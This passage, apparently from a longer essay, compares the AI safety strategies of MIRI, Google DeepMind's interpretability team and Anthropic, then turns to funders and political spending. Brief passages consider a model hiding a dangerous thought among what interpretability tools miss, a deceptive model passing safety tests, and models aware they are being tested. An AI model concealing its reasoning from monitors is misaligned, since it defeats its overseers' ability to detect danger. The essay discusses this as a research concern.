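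In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether these features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those the detector was trained on. For comparison, they used a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The probe took little compute and did better. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

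By December, the team had applied the same reasoning to its whole programme. The team now looks for problems that must be solved for advanced AI to go well, chooses those it is unusually good at, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For example, researchers might train a model to keep a secret and see whether their tools can find it. The team also advises trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and putting a time limit on work that starts from curiosity.

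In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic, whose researchers had studied a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, worked best, and more complicated methods did worse.

The decision assumes that imperfect tools can help. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's view as a hope that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people "muddle through", as long as they used other methods too. If a dangerous thought were as easy to spot as any other, such a tool would catch it about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). But a model trying to hide a dangerous thought might keep it among the 19% that the tool misses.

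Critics think the team has given up the main benefit of interpretability. A comment on *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that research into a model's internals takes a lot of resources, but now has to beat methods that ignore the internals and need far fewer. Projects that score well will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Understanding matters because a complete account of a model could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to probe for.

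Sparse autoencoders may not have been providing that kind of understanding. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose features were all known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. This supports the team's decision about one tool but doesn't rule out a better one. A researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team has defended the more ambitious approach, so the field can still find out whether a better tool is possible.

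### Anthropic prepares for three versions of the problem

Anthropic took a third approach in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement from March 2023. The company said it didn't know how hard alignment would be, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the remaining dangers are mainly misuse and AI's effects on society. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it.

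Anthropic planned to develop techniques for making models safer and better tests of how safe they are. It thought both would be useful in all three cases. If alignment is easy, the tests will confirm that the techniques work. If it is moderately hard, the techniques may prevent a disaster. If it is impossible, the techniques will keep failing, and the tests will provide evidence that could persuade the rest of the world to stop. The company said it should act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had good evidence against it.

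This is close to Carlsmith's sum over possible problems, and it makes sense for someone who is uncertain. It is weakest in the pessimistic case, where Anthropic would have to conclude that its own product should not exist and say so while its competitors kept selling theirs. It would also have to recognise the situation using tests that a sufficiently deceptive model might pass.

Anthropic's public documents from 2026 give mixed evidence about whether it would do this. Its risk reports disclose embarrassing failures, and its work on inoculation prompting and the automated researchers fits the intermediate case. In June, Anthropic wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that institutions and alignment research could catch up. But four months earlier it had weakened its own promise to pause. These documents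 suggest that Anthropic would rather stop with others than alone.

The three decisions rest on different assumptions:

| Organisation | Chance of success | Central problem | Its own advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Very low for research, slightly better for a halt | Persuading governments to stop | Long experience of explaining the danger |
| Google DeepMind's team | High enough for imperfect tools to matter | Specific obstacles to safe advanced AI | Skill with the internals of models |
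| Anthropic | Unknown, from good to hopeless | Making models safer while finding out how hard that is | Its own advanced models to study |

Each organisation could be right about its own advantages, but they can't all be right about the odds of technical research succeeding in time. If MIRI is right, the other two are working on techniques that won't be ready in time, but if Nanda's hope is justified, MIRI has given up on the kind of work that could succeed.

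### What a funder can do that a person can't

A funder doesn't have to decide which of them is right. It can pay for a treaty draft, a better probe and a test of how hard alignment is, whereas someone like Ruth has only one year to spend. The argument from diminishing returns supports spreading money this way, and a funder is in a much better position than an individual to act on it.

A funder can also see gaps that applicants might not, since the applicants may know nothing about one another. If 40 groups apply for money to study deception and none to study the theft of models, the funder can advertise for proposals on model theft or pay someone to start a group to study it.

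Coordination is another job that no single group has much reason to pay for. Suppose six safety teams each record their test results differently, and each will spend ten months of staff time converting the others' data. An engineer could design a shared format in twelve months. No team would fund that work to save itself ten months, but a funder would, because it would save the six teams 60 months in total.

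Finally, a funder can keep its money for a better project if none looks good enough this year, whereas Ruth can't save this year's working time for 2030. However, a funder's mistakes have larger effects for the same reason that its successes do. If one large donor wrongly believes that a topic is useless, a whole group of researchers may have to leave it.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

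*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2025, reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The total works out to roughly $107 million a year, about 13 times MIRI's budget for 2026. It includes funding for non-profits, universities and individual researchers, but the article does not break it down into technical research, policy and field-building.

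The clearest account of how Open Philanthropy divides the work is *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written in 2021 by the head of its AI governance grants. According to the paper, Open Philanthropy funded alignment research as one half of the work, and research and other efforts on the laws, norms and institutions that will shape AI's effects as the other. The activities it supported included field-building (such as scholarships and career advice), research into which goals were worth pursuing, and advice for people who might later have influence.

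The writer said the governance half had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants, and named three bottlenecks:

1. Very few people cared about humanity's long-term future in the way the funder did (the writer guessed a few thousand worldwide), and fewer still had the skills for AI governance.
2. Nobody knew which intermediate goals would help. Experienced people disagreed even about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk.
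3. It was difficult to turn these uncertainties into research projects that someone with a different outlook could do well.

The second bottleneck also limits the other two. If a funder knew that, say, a licensing law would clearly reduce the risk, it could hire any competent lawyer to work on it, regardless of the lawyer's views on the long-term future. Without that knowledge, it has to find people who will keep asking whether the law is a good idea at all. After hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other experienced people, the writer thought there might be even less agreement about them than a few years earlier.

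These were personal views, and the first bottleneck has eased a lot since 2021 as the field has grown, but the second remains. For example, the dispute over whether to centralise control of AI is about which goal to pursue, so more applicants won't settle it.

### Do funders prefer what they can measure?

Some people in the field say that funders have strongly favoured technical work, probably because it is easier to tell whether it succeeded. Wentworth described how the same preference could arise in individual researchers. A funder can make this worse, since people who need a salary will study what the funder pays for.

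In a related criticism, Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided", Transformer reports, and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers connected with them. His complaint is about taste as much as measurement. When Google DeepMind's team started measuring more strictly, it did less of the research that had become popular.

That report gives no breakdown of Coefficient Giving's $205 million, so the total can't show whether the charge is true of the field's largest funder. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is one large counterexample. Even if most of the money goes to technical work, measurability may not be the reason, because a funder might think technical work is better.

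The usual reply to the charge is that ambitious work nobody can check may use up money for years without achieving anything. MIRI's 2017 programme ran for about three years before its leaders said it had largely failed. They were unusually frank, and a less candid group could have continued for ten years.

Whether funders should insist on early results depends on how well those results predict success. Suppose a funder backs ten ambitious projects for six years at $1 million a year each, and one will work. That costs $60 million per success. Now suppose the funder tests all ten after two years and, based on the results, stops 80% of the projects that would fail.

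| Chance that the test spares the good project | Average cost | Average successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $60 million | 1 | $60 million |
| 75% | $30 million | 0.75 | $40 million |
| 40% | $29 million | 0.4 | $72 million |

A mediocre test is worth using even if it sometimes stops the project that would have worked. But if that project would pass less than about half the time, the funder would do better to have no test and accept the waste. A test based only on publications or a rising score could easily be that bad for an unusual project. People who complain about measurability and those who complain about waste may therefore be thinking of different tests.

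A funder can sometimes find a better test by asking the applicants. Tom can't show after a year that he has reduced the risk from interacting agents, but he could say in advance that if no company has agreed to share data by then, his plan isn't working.

### Paying someone to run a whole problem

A funder might improve on separate grants by paying a "general manager" for a problem. At a company, a general manager is responsible for the results of a whole line of business and can use whatever mix of engineering, sales and hiring it needs. A funder could, for example, give someone the same role in preventing the theft of advanced models.

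This manager would begin by listing everything that has to happen. Companies need better hardware, someone has to test their defences, and perhaps a government has to share intelligence about attackers. The manager would then find out who is already doing each part, pay for the missing ones, and stop paying for those that turn out not to matter. Some of the work would be very narrow and some would be lobbying.

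This arrangement resembles the "heroic responsibility" in *Path to Victory*, except that the manager has a salary, a budget and an employer who can end it. These differences are useful because gaps can form when people only assume that somebody is in charge, as the twelve-problem example showed. A named manager makes the gaps easier to see and gives the funder someone to ask about them.

However, unlike a business manager, who can give orders, the manager of a public problem mostly has to persuade people who work for somebody else. The second bottleneck is also a problem here. If nobody knows which goals are good, a manager may efficiently pursue a bad one, and the funder will have backed many projects that share the same mistake. The idea therefore seems better suited to stolen models, where people broadly agree on what success would look like, than to gradual disempowerment, where they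 don't.

### A flood of political money

In 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in *The Flood* that AI safety might soon have too much money in one place. He explained that many employees of AI companies were about to become very rich when those companies sold shares to the public. Quite a few of them cared about safety and might want to spend money on American politics, but they would find only a handful of groups ready to take it, most with similar tactics.

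Leicht's first example is the Great American AI Act, a draft law of nearly 300 pages. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against one of its two sponsors. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, thinks the groups had defensible reasons, since they expected a better deal later and had allies who would never accept this one. But he worries that politicians with unusual ideas about safety will now keep them to themselves.

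His second example is a Democratic primary in New York, where one network of political groups spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety, and a rival network spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost to the candidate who had been the favourite from the start. Leicht puts the spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million, more than twice what MIRI planned to spend in 2026. He says that fights like this have led congressional leaders to advise members not to take a position on AI at all.

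He thinks money helps most when it gets a politician to care about the issue, which takes a suitable message and enough support to stick to it. After that, extra money mostly goes into trying to win elections, where the other side can spend too. So he wants many separate groups that can speak to different parts of both parties. A concern shared across the political spectrum is harder for an opponent to attack than one small cluster of donors.

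Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, so an all-in campaign might win in Congress and still fail to make AI safer. He takes seriously the opposing view of some strategists, who think that Democrats will lead any regulation of technology, that they can't win without unions and child-safety groups, and that one large, disciplined campaign is the only realistic option.

One defeat in a primary is weak evidence for a general rule, and Leicht's remedy has a drawback he doesn't fully address. He welcomes some conflict between safety groups, but the unilateralist's curse gets worse as more groups can act alone. Twenty small groups could produce more embarrassing advertisements than three large ones.

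His practical advice avoids much of this problem because it mainly concerns timing. New political groups need experienced staff, a reputation and months of testing messages before they can use a large donation well. He therefore suggests that future donors say now what they would like to fund, and that existing foundations look for founders and pay for the first year.
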